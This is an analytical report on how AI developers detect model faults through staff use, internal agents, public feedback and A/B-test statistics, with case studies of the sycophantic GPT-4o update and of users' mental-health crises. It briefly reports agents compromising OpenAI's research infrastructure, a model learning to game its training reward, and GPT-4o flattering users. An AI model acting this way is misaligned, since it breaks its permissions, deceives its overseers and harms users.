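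People are bad at this even when they don't work for the company that made the model. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers chose the tasks in advance and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Claude models from the first half of 2025.

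The researchers measured the change in completion time as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

after adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks. Before starting, the programmers expected *S* to be −24%. Afterwards they believed that it had been −20%. It was in fact +19%. On these figures, a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and the programmer came away thinking it had taken 80.

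These people had the qualities that make staff good at finding faults. They were experts doing long tasks on code they knew well, and they could check the results. They noticed individual faults, since they accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most reported having to make major changes to its code. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. But they didn't add up the time they lost to the faults. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

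The programmers also tended to keep using Cursor. This is awkward for a developer that, like the Claude Code team, relies on internal retention to decide whether a feature is ready. Retention shows that people prefer to work with a tool, perhaps for good reasons, but it doesn't show that the tool saves them time.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other kinds of work or to later models. It would be wrong to assume that current AI slows programmers down. In a follow-up experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. For those ten, AI cut completion times by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the newcomers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, but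 METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than these estimates.

Its reason is that programmers' enthusiasm for AI had begun to distort the experiment. More of them refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some off. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it. The experiment therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI seemed most useful. An AI developer would have the same problem if it tried to measure a model's value by taking the model away from some of its staff.

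Staff who are skilled at using a model can also miss its faults. Anthropic's engineers learned which tasks Claude handled well and gave it those. A model that fails at 5% of debugging tasks and 50% of design tasks will fail 27.5% of the time if staff give it equal numbers of each. If they learn to give it nine debugging tasks for every design task, it will fail 9.5% of the time, even though the model hasn't changed. An engineer who looks only at the overall failure rate might conclude that the company had fixed most of the problem. Anthropic partly avoids this mistake by reporting success separately for trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended tasks, but staff may still be choosing the easier tasks within each group.

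The way a company asks for an estimate can also inflate it. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because, for instance, a researcher can now build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the time it used to take, but the project may have had little need of one. Staff at Anthropic cited dashboards as an example of the 27% of their Claude-assisted work that they would not otherwise have done. Anthropic's March 2026 poll handled this problem better by asking only about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway.

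METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in its survey. METR suspects that its earlier trial had taught them to distrust their impressions, though it says they may have overcorrected or may do different work. The survey also had weaknesses, including a response rate of about 2% among people METR contacted by email. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers before the people who use the tools.

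A company's staff may also understate what a model can do, if a high estimate would be inconvenient. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. It used the answers as its main evidence that the model could not automate AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the survey because the lowest probability that respondents could choose was "<50%", which would cover both a negligible risk and a 49% one. It also says that a heading in the survey, which referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", might encourage low answers.

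Five of the 16 respondents at first gave a higher probability. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant. After that, 15 respondents put the chance below 50%, and one never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard to change an answer, but METR had received only summaries of the conversations.

METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based that judgment largely on evidence from outside Anthropic, including its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating any of the sciences in question.

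## What do a developer's own AI agents reveal as users?

An AI agent that does research for a developer uses the developer's tools much as an engineer does. To launch a training run, for example, it reads the documentation, writes a configuration file, submits the job to a cluster of chips and reads any error message. It may also call other models to do part of the work or to grade the result. If the documentation names an option that no longer exists, the agent will get the same error as a new employee.

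An employee who hits that error may find the right option, carry on and never mention it. The agent's trajectory contains the failed command, the error message and everything the agent tried next, even if the agent finished the task. An engineer has to work out whether the fault lies in the tool or in the model using it. Agents also work in parallel and overnight, so an outdated page that misleads one new employee a month might mislead hundreds of agents in a day.

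Agents can also find weaknesses that a well-behaved employee would never look for. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company shut down the service that runs its training containers (isolated environments) on 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI later restored the service with significant extra restrictions.

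### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, that is 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, including parallel agents and any subagents they start. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The figure measures time regardless of what the agents achieve, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a whole workday. But a developer can learn from the hopeless approach too, so the figure is a better guide to how much feedback agents can supply than to how fast research is progressing.

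Among active users in OpenAI's research department, median output from Codex, the company's coding agent, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in the previous November, according to OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work*. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August that category had expanded, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs had also grown notably, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. The agents therefore test OpenAI's code and clusters thoroughly, but they reveal little about how well a model would choose a research programme.

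A later edition, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, has data up to October 2026. It covers tasks that agents completed on their own and groups them by how long they would have taken a person.

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied with the type of work as well as its length. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The last two categories are more useful for finding faults because most attempts failed.

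In the six months before the September report, a person intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. These interventions are valuable feedback because, unlike failures that nobody watched, they show when somebody thought the agent was going wrong and what that person wanted instead.

In *Turning compute into intelligence*, an article by Air Street Press on an investor's website, an Anthropic researcher measures progress by how often people have to intervene. But the same article reports that people at AI companies no longer supervise every step of their agents' work. They will intervene less often when they stop watching, whether or not the model has improved.

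OpenAI counted successes for its September report with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines a task and labels its outcome. It included only tasks for which it could find a ground truth, meaning evidence of the outcome that doesn't depend on the agent's own account, such as whether a job ran to completion. It left out tasks whose outcome the classifier labeled uncertain, as well as any point on its graph based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

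These omissions could matter a great deal. Suppose a classifier can judge 60 of every 100 tasks, and agents succeed at 46% of those, or about 28 tasks. The overall success rate could then be anywhere from 28% to 68%, depending on the other 40. The missing tasks are also unlikely to be a random sample, because checking whether a program runs is easy, while learning whether an agent drew the right lesson from an experiment may take months.

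OpenAI also has evidence that doesn't depend on a classifier. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the company's main support channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, they haven't moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one ended its office hours to work on improving its systems.

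This saves everyone time, but it also removes a source of bug reports. The team that owns a tool learns that an error is confusing when twenty researchers ask about it, but if twenty agents each work around the error, the researchers are satisfied and the team hears nothing. The information is still in the trajectories, but the team has to search for it.

### How Anthropic rates its own automation

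Anthropic has reported running about 30,000 agents at a time on one internal platform. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the figure on 17 September, and *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (EconoTimes, 2026) still used it a month later.

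*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its own work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and arranged them into a hierarchy of 542 kinds of work, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model used these findings to assign each kind a level from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. AI counts as leading the work at AL4, where it does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. No work reached AL5, but over 90% was at least collaborative.

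An obvious weakness of the index is that Claude models both gathered and graded the evidence about Claude. A second Claude can catch the first one's careless mistakes, but it is less likely to catch mistakes that Claude models tend to make, such as crediting an agent with a decision that an engineer had already made in conversation.

Even a perfectly accurate index would show only who did the work, not whether research as a whole has become faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that question, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

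The index is still relevant to feedback. When an engineer and a model write a program together, the engineer's objections are recorded as they arise, but if the model leads, the engineer may see little except the instruction and the result. As more work moves up the scale, the developer gets longer trajectories with fewer human comments and depends more on software to find faults.

### From a trajectory to a fix

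Suppose agents keep failing to launch training runs because a documentation page gives an outdated option. To use the agents' trajectories to correct the page, or to make the model cope better with outdated pages, the developer has to check outcomes, group the failures, and test a fix. It may then build a training task.

Checking outcomes requires a ground truth, which is easy to get in this example because a program can detect whether each job started. For less clear-cut work, developers often use a model as the judge, as Anthropic does when it rates coding sessions. This can make agents look better than they are. If agents succeed at 40% of their tasks and the judge rates one in five failures as a success, the measured rate is 52%. Worse, the developer won't examine the failures that were rated as successes, and these may be the ones with the mistakes that are hardest to spot.

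A model can group the failures without a ground truth by reading the error messages and putting together those that seem to have the same cause. If it groups them badly, an engineer will find out when the proposed fix doesn't work. But someone has to decide which groups deserve attention, because people can read only a tiny fraction of the records.

According to IT之家, Anthropic's software for monitoring dangerous behaviour flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes the 50 or so with the highest priority to people. A different system checks actions before agents carry them out. In August 2026 it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, or over 20,000 actions. These systems look for danger rather than ordinary bugs, but a team that wanted to learn from failed commands would probably have a similar volume of records to sort through.

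Next, an engineer or another agent proposes a cause and tests a fix. This again requires a ground truth. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a few lines of text about the problem. Claude changed one setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging flag, then showed that the flag reliably caused the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days. Claude could test each guess without asking anyone because the result was clear from whether the job crashed.

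Clear tests also let agents fix errors in bulk. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs call its models. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

If the fix is a new page of documentation or a new prompt, the developer can run the same tasks with the old and new text and compare the results. Agents are especially convenient for this because the developer can start afresh with each run, whereas an employee who has learned the correct option can't forget it before trying the page again. If 35 of 100 agents launch the run with the old page and 60 of 100 with the new one, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

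Fixes can introduce new faults, so Anthropic has a Claude reviewer read proposed changes to its code before they take effect. When the company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service, it found that automated review would have caught about a third of them. This is a good result for a check that takes engineers little time, but most of the bugs would still have got through.

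Sometimes the model is at fault. For instance, an agent may repeat the same failed command twenty times instead of looking for the right option. A developer can turn that trajectory into a training task by restoring the files, giving the model the same instruction and rewarding it if the job starts. The ground truth has to be stricter here than before, because training reinforces anything that passes the check, including cheating. Cursor's Composer learned to make invalid tool calls for this reason.

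One of Anthropic's tests has the parts a good training task would need. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of four times. Without the correctness checks, a model could get a better time by leaving out some of the training.

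A sound check may still measure something narrower than the developer cares about. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored their solutions by

*G* = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached a *G* of about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, over 800 hours of combined running time and at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. And the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents had solved the problem in the form that their score could measure.

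### Why 30,000 agents may count as ten

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If the model misreads an ambiguous sentence in a manual, thousands of agents may misread it in the same way, and their agreement will look like strong evidence that the sentence is clear.

Statisticians have a standard way to express how much information this costs. Suppose that *n* agents each rate the clarity of a manual, and that the error in each rating has variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the ratings has a variance of σ²/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as the developer adds agents. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the variance is instead

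(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

The effective sample size is the number of independent raters whose average would be equally precise. Setting the expression above equal to σ²/*n*_eff gives

*n*_eff = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

For 30,000 agents and a correlation of 0.1, *n*_eff is 30,000 / 3,000.9, or almost exactly 10. Doubling the number of agents hardly changes the result, because *n*_eff can never exceed 1/*r*. Averaging cancels the errors peculiar to each agent, but not the error they all share. Suppose the developer wants to know what share of users would find the manual confusing, and the true answer is 20%. The standard error would be about 0.2 percentage points with 30,000 independent raters, but nearly 13 with ten.

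The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the true value will vary with the question. At 0.01, the same agents would count as about 100. A developer could lower the correlation by giving agents different instructions or running them on several models, although models trained on much the same text will probably still share some errors.

A developer can use 30,000 runs on varied tasks to estimate very precisely how often its current model fails at the tasks its staff set. In that case, the habits the agents share are part of what it is measuring. The small effective sample becomes a problem when the developer treats the agents as a stand-in for other users, who don't have those habits.

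The formula doesn't apply to a search for separate software bugs, because the developer isn't estimating an average. If one agent finds a fault in the code that loads data and another finds a fault in the code that saves a model, the developer has learned of two faults, however similar the agents are, and can confirm each one by reproducing it. Claude's 800 fixes, for example, still count as 800 even though the same model made them all.

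Shared blind spots still limit such a search, but in a different way. Suppose a program has 100 bugs and the model can recognise 90 of them. If 300 agents work on the same part of the code and each has a 1% chance of noticing a particular one of those 90, the probability that at least one agent notices it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Adding agents will therefore bring the total found close to 90 quite quickly, but it won't uncover the ten bugs that the model can't recognise.

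Agents also lack needs of their own that a product could meet or harm. An agent that gives another agent bad tax advice can cause a task to fail, but neither agent has to pay a tax penalty. If a researcher asks for a dashboard and never opens it, the agent that built it has still followed the instruction, and its trajectory will look like a success. A developer can tell an agent to play a taxpayer or a teacher, but the agent's complaints will depend on what the model already knows about such people.

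## How much do the number and variety of users matter?

More users make a rare fault appear sooner, but only if it can happen to them. A company could double its staff and still never see a mistake that its model makes only in Burmese, or only when a teenager asks for help. With more users, a developer can also measure smaller differences between two versions of a model.

### How soon a rare fault appears

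The earlier calculation for a common fault also works for rare ones. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of independent conversations, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a developer's 5,000 staff each have 20 conversations a day with a new model, they will have 3 million in 30 days. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 95% chance of appearing in that time. For a fault that occurs once in 100 million, the chance is about 3%, and staff would need more than eight years to raise it to 95%. In a public service with a billion conversations a day, that fault would occur about ten times daily.

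The billion is an invented figure, but plausible for a large service. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, reports that people on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. One conversation can contain many messages.

If staff go the whole month without seeing a fault, the developer can use the "rule of three" to estimate how common it might still be. If an event hasn't happened in *n* trials, its rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that all *n* trials go well, equal to 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 2.996/*n*. After 3 million conversations without the fault, the developer can be 95% confident that it occurs less than once in a million conversations. But a fault just below that limit would occur almost 1,000 times a day on the public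 service.

The 3 million conversations come from 5,000 people with settled habits, so they carry less information than the independent conversations that both calculations assume. Agents that run on the same model likewise provide less information than their number suggests. Suppose a fault appears only for people who never start a new conversation. The relevant sample size is then the number of people. If none of the 5,000 staff has this habit, up to one person in about 1,700 could still have it, by the rule of three. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at roughly 900 million, so up to 540,000 of them could encounter the fault.

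Developers can partly make up for low volume by forecasting. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, start from the fact that each query has its own probability of producing a bad answer. The chance of at least one bad answer is then

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ),

and a few dangerous queries often contribute most of it. A normal test puts each query to the model once and records whether it fails. Jones and colleagues instead estimated how likely each query was to cause a failure, even when the chance was tiny, and found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. With 1,000 queries, a developer can see how the probability rises from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. It can then extend the line to the top 0.001%, the level to expect from the worst query in 100,000.

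The researchers tried this on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer about a dangerous behaviour it has chosen in advance to test for, provided the test queries resemble the ones that users will send. But the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, whereas a month of public use in the example above is 10,000 times as large as a month of staff use.

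### From a fault to a report

The developer learns nothing from a fault until somebody notices and reports it. If a user who encounters the fault notices and reports it with probability *q*, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ.

For the public, *q* is probably very low. In a sample of one in 10,000 ChatGPT conversations from June 2024 to June 2025, Chatterji and colleagues found about 60,000 answers that users had rated and then followed with another message. This implies about 600 million such ratings across all conversations. If daily messages grew steadily from 451 million to 2.6 billion over that year, users sent roughly 500 billion in total and rated roughly one answer in a thousand.

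The table shows the expected numbers over 30 days, assuming that staff report half the faults they meet and the public reports one in a thousand.

| How often the fault occurs | Staff meet it | Staff report it | The public meets it | The public reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3 | 1.5 | 30,000 | 30 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.03 | 0.015 | 300 | 0.3 |

The public has 10,000 times as many conversations as the staff but sends only 20 times as many reports. The rarer fault affects 300 people in a month, and probably none of them reports it.

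The developer must also spot reports of a fault among all the other complaints. Of the ratings that Chatterji and colleagues studied, 86% were thumbs-up. The remaining 14% would come to more than 200,000 thumbs-down a day, or over six million a month. An engineer would have to pick out 30 reports of one fault from that month's total.

Software that reads conversations could find faults without waiting for users to click a rating, but dissatisfaction is hard to recognise in text. OpenAI used a model to judge from a user's next message whether the previous answer had been good. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with human judges was 0.14. The human judges also agreed little with one another, at 0.20. When users had clicked thumbs-down, the model classified the exchange as good about as often as it classified it as bad.

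Some people can't report a fault because they don't know it happened. A programmer finds out when the code crashes, but someone who asks about a rash may never learn that the advice was wrong.

### Faults that affect one group

Overall frequency depends on who the users are. Let *w* be the share of conversations that come from a group and *r* the rate at which the fault occurs in that group. The overall frequency is the sum over all groups,

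*f* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

Over half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (2026). Among languages with more than a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest increases in June 2026. Suppose Burmese accounts for 0.1% of a service's conversations, and the model garbles the dose of a medicine in one of every 10,000 Burmese conversations. The mistake would then occur in one of every 10 million conversations overall, or 100 times a day on a service with a billion daily conversations.

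If nobody on the staff writes to the model in Burmese, *w* is zero inside the company, and so is the fault's frequency, whether staff have 3 million conversations or 3 trillion. The rule of three is misleading here because it puts an upper bound on the fault's rate only in conversations like those the staff had. A hundred Burmese speakers who used the model in their own language as often as the staff use it would have 60,000 conversations in a month and could expect to encounter the fault six times.

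A developer with a few employees from a group can weight their feedback to match the group's share of the public. This works only if those employees use the model the way the rest of the group does. A Burmese engineer at an AI company, for example, may write to the model in English all day.

Distressed teenagers are a harder case. A model might respond well when someone mentions self-harm outright but miss the hints of a fifteen-year-old who writes in slang. If 5% of users are teenagers, 2% of those teenagers are in distress, and the model misreads the hints of 1% of the distressed group, the fault affects one user in 100,000. That would be 9,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, but none of the developer's staff, who are all adults. The teenagers may not realise that a better answer was possible, and their parents may see the conversation much later or never.

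Published data on how people use ChatGPT don't fill this gap, because Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who gave their age as under 18. OpenAI's newer data exclude them too.

### What the public uses chatbots for

The public also brings different tasks to a model. OpenAI's Signals programme, which publishes data on ChatGPT use, has a model classify a million consumer messages a month by topic. The table combines figures from Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026).

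| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and health | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |

Over the same period, the share of messages related to work fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. Coding and research, which dominate a developer's internal use, are therefore a small part of what consumers do with ChatGPT. Work use also varies widely by occupation. Chatterji and colleagues found that technical help made up 37% of work messages from people in computer-related occupations, 16% of those from engineers and scientists, and about 8% of those from everyone else.

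Even a topic that makes up a small share of messages can come up millions of times a day. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages in the 2025 study, or about 50 million a day at that June's volume. Requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10.2%, or well over 200 million a day. A developer's staff rarely need a model to teach fractions to a nine-year-old, though they might ask it to explain an unfamiliar algorithm.

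The exact shares are uncertain. The 2025 study and Signals use the same instructions for classifying messages, but Search Engine Journal points out that they show different growth in information-seeking. It rose from 14% to 24% in about a year in the study, and from 16.7% to 18.3% in Signals. They sampled messages differently, so combining their figures into one trend would be misleading. But both show that programming is a small fraction of consumer use.

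They also leave out business accounts and Codex, where outside use looks more like a developer's own. Among OpenAI's enterprise customers, Codex produced 64% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI detecta una brecha creciente en el uso empresarial de agentes* (2026). That figure counts tokens, and agents produce a lot of them, so it doesn't mean 64% of tasks went to Codex. Since February, the number of weekly Codex users had grown fivefold among engineers, 41-fold in sales and 108-fold in legal departments. OpenAI gave no absolute numbers, and the legal departments may have started with very few users. Still, an agent that works through a company's contracts can fail in ways that an agent writing training code would not.

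Releasing a product in one country would give a developer more varied users than its staff, but their mix would still differ from that of users worldwide. The Decoder reports that almost 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users live outside the United States and Canada. In India, people aged 18 to 24 send half of all messages, compared with about a third worldwide, according to Mint's *ChatGPT crosses 100 million weekly users in India*. The mix of uses also changes over time. Across 74 countries, the ten most common work activities made up an average of 56.0% of each country's work messages in early 2025 and 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026. A group of testers that matched the public in 2025 would therefore have been somewhat less representative by late 2026.

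### Small differences between versions

A developer may need many users even to measure a change that affects everyone. Suppose it runs an A/B test to see whether a new version helps more people finish their tasks. The usual rule of thumb for the number of users in each arm (the group that gets one version) is

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²,

where *p* is now the share of users who finish and *d* is the smallest difference the developer wants to detect. The 16 reflects two conventional standards, a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size *d*. To meet them, *d* has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The squared standard error of the difference between two arms is 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and 2 × 2.8² is about 16.

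If half of users finish their tasks, detecting a difference of one percentage point takes 40,000 users in each arm of an A/B test. A company that splits 5,000 staff into two arms of 2,500 can detect a difference of about four points.

A test on staff can detect smaller differences if the developer measures each person many times. In 30 days, each has 600 conversations. If the results of one person's conversations have a correlation of 0.1, those 600 count as about ten independent ones, and the test can detect a difference of about 1.3 points. Running the test for longer would hardly help. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) treats the number of users and the length of a test as separate decisions.

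Differences too small for a developer's staff to detect can still matter, because a model can improve through many small changes. Twenty changes that each help by half a point could add up to ten points, but a developer that can't measure half a point can't tell which changes to keep. Detecting each one would take 160,000 users in each arm.

Rare harms require still larger tests. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a seriously bad experience with the old version, and the new version raises this to 1.1 in 1,000. Detecting the increase takes about 1.6 million users in each arm of the test. On a service with 900 million users, the increase would mean 90,000 more people having a seriously bad experience.

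A developer also needs more users when it wants to study a particular group. To detect a one-point difference among people who make up 1% of users, it needs 40,000 of them in each arm, which means 4 million users per arm unless it recruits the group directly.

### Effects that take months

Some effects take a long time to appear, however many people use the model. If pupils who get a model's help with their homework do worse in an exam at the end of the year, the developer can't find out until the exam, so *U* in the formula for loop time is most of a year.

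People also change how they use a model as they get to know it. After six months on ChatGPT, they send about 50% more messages a day and try twice as many different tasks, according to Search Engine Journal's report on OpenAI's data. Part of this difference may be because people who find ChatGPT useless stop using it, but a 30-day trial with newcomers would still miss much of what experienced users do.

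A larger test can detect a steadily growing effect sooner. Suppose half of users check a model's answers, and a new version reduces that share by 0.1 percentage points a week. With 2,500 users in each arm, the developer can't reliably detect the change until it reaches four points, after 40 weeks. Detection takes ten weeks with 40,000 users in each arm and one week with 4 million.

A harm that stays hidden for a year and then appears all at once gives no such warning. By then the developer has probably replaced the model. The developer could keep some users on the old version to finish the test, but it would then be studying a model that most people no longer use. Staff who try each intermediate version may switch even more often, which makes a slow effect even harder to trace to any one model.

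## Which problems have staff use and internal tests missed?

Rarity explains fewer of the faults that have reached the public than the arithmetic might suggest. In several well-documented cases, staff had noticed something wrong before release, or the fault was fairly common but hard to recognise. In one famous early failure, in 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine made threats in long conversations and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). In another, in 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the model-written summaries above its search results, suggested putting glue on pizza. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published detailed accounts of their own failures, which allow a comparison of what insiders and outsiders saw.

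### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It validated people's doubts and urged impulsive actions. When someone mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential.

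OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update. Offline tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they were also more likely to come back every day. But in a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model to get a feel for it, some said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite this subjective impression.

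Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, staff had identified the problem before the launch. Still, a company that blocked every update somebody disliked would release very few. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, expresses some sympathy for OpenAI, because models often behave oddly during development and testers can easily talk themselves into or out of believing that something is wrong.

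Data from outside users misled OpenAI twice. During training, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the new reward weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test then measured much the same thing, whether users liked the answers. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

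After the release, OpenAI took two days to see that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours. Public use revealed the problem that the A/B test had missed, probably because people could now complain in words. Test participants could click on a thumb or return the next day, but neither would show OpenAI that its model's responses had become too flattering.

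More internal use would have added little, since staff had already noticed the problem. A test for sycophancy would have helped more, and Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over a behavioural problem even when the A/B results are good.

The public was worse at finding this fault than the quick rollback suggests. Outsiders caught the extreme version within days, but a milder one had already been in use for a month. OpenAI went back to that milder version, from late March, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. Reverting further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

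### Distress and attachment

Some ChatGPT users had problems much worse than unearned praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Reporters sought out these cases, so the count doesn't show how common such crises are or how often the chatbot caused them.

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI executives began getting puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. The company had an enormous number of conversations on record, but its investigators were searching them for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

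OpenAI had earlier warnings too. In 2020, policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tested its technology with questions about eating disorders and suicide, after users of Replika, a companion app built on it, had come to depend on their chatbots. She found it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this may be because lonely or unhappy people use it more. The researchers considered suggesting breaks to people in very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months.

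OpenAI published its first estimates of the scale in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, with some overlap. OpenAI warns that the figures could change significantly, because a detector for something this rare will flag many people by mistake. The figures also include people who would have been in distress even without ChatGPT.

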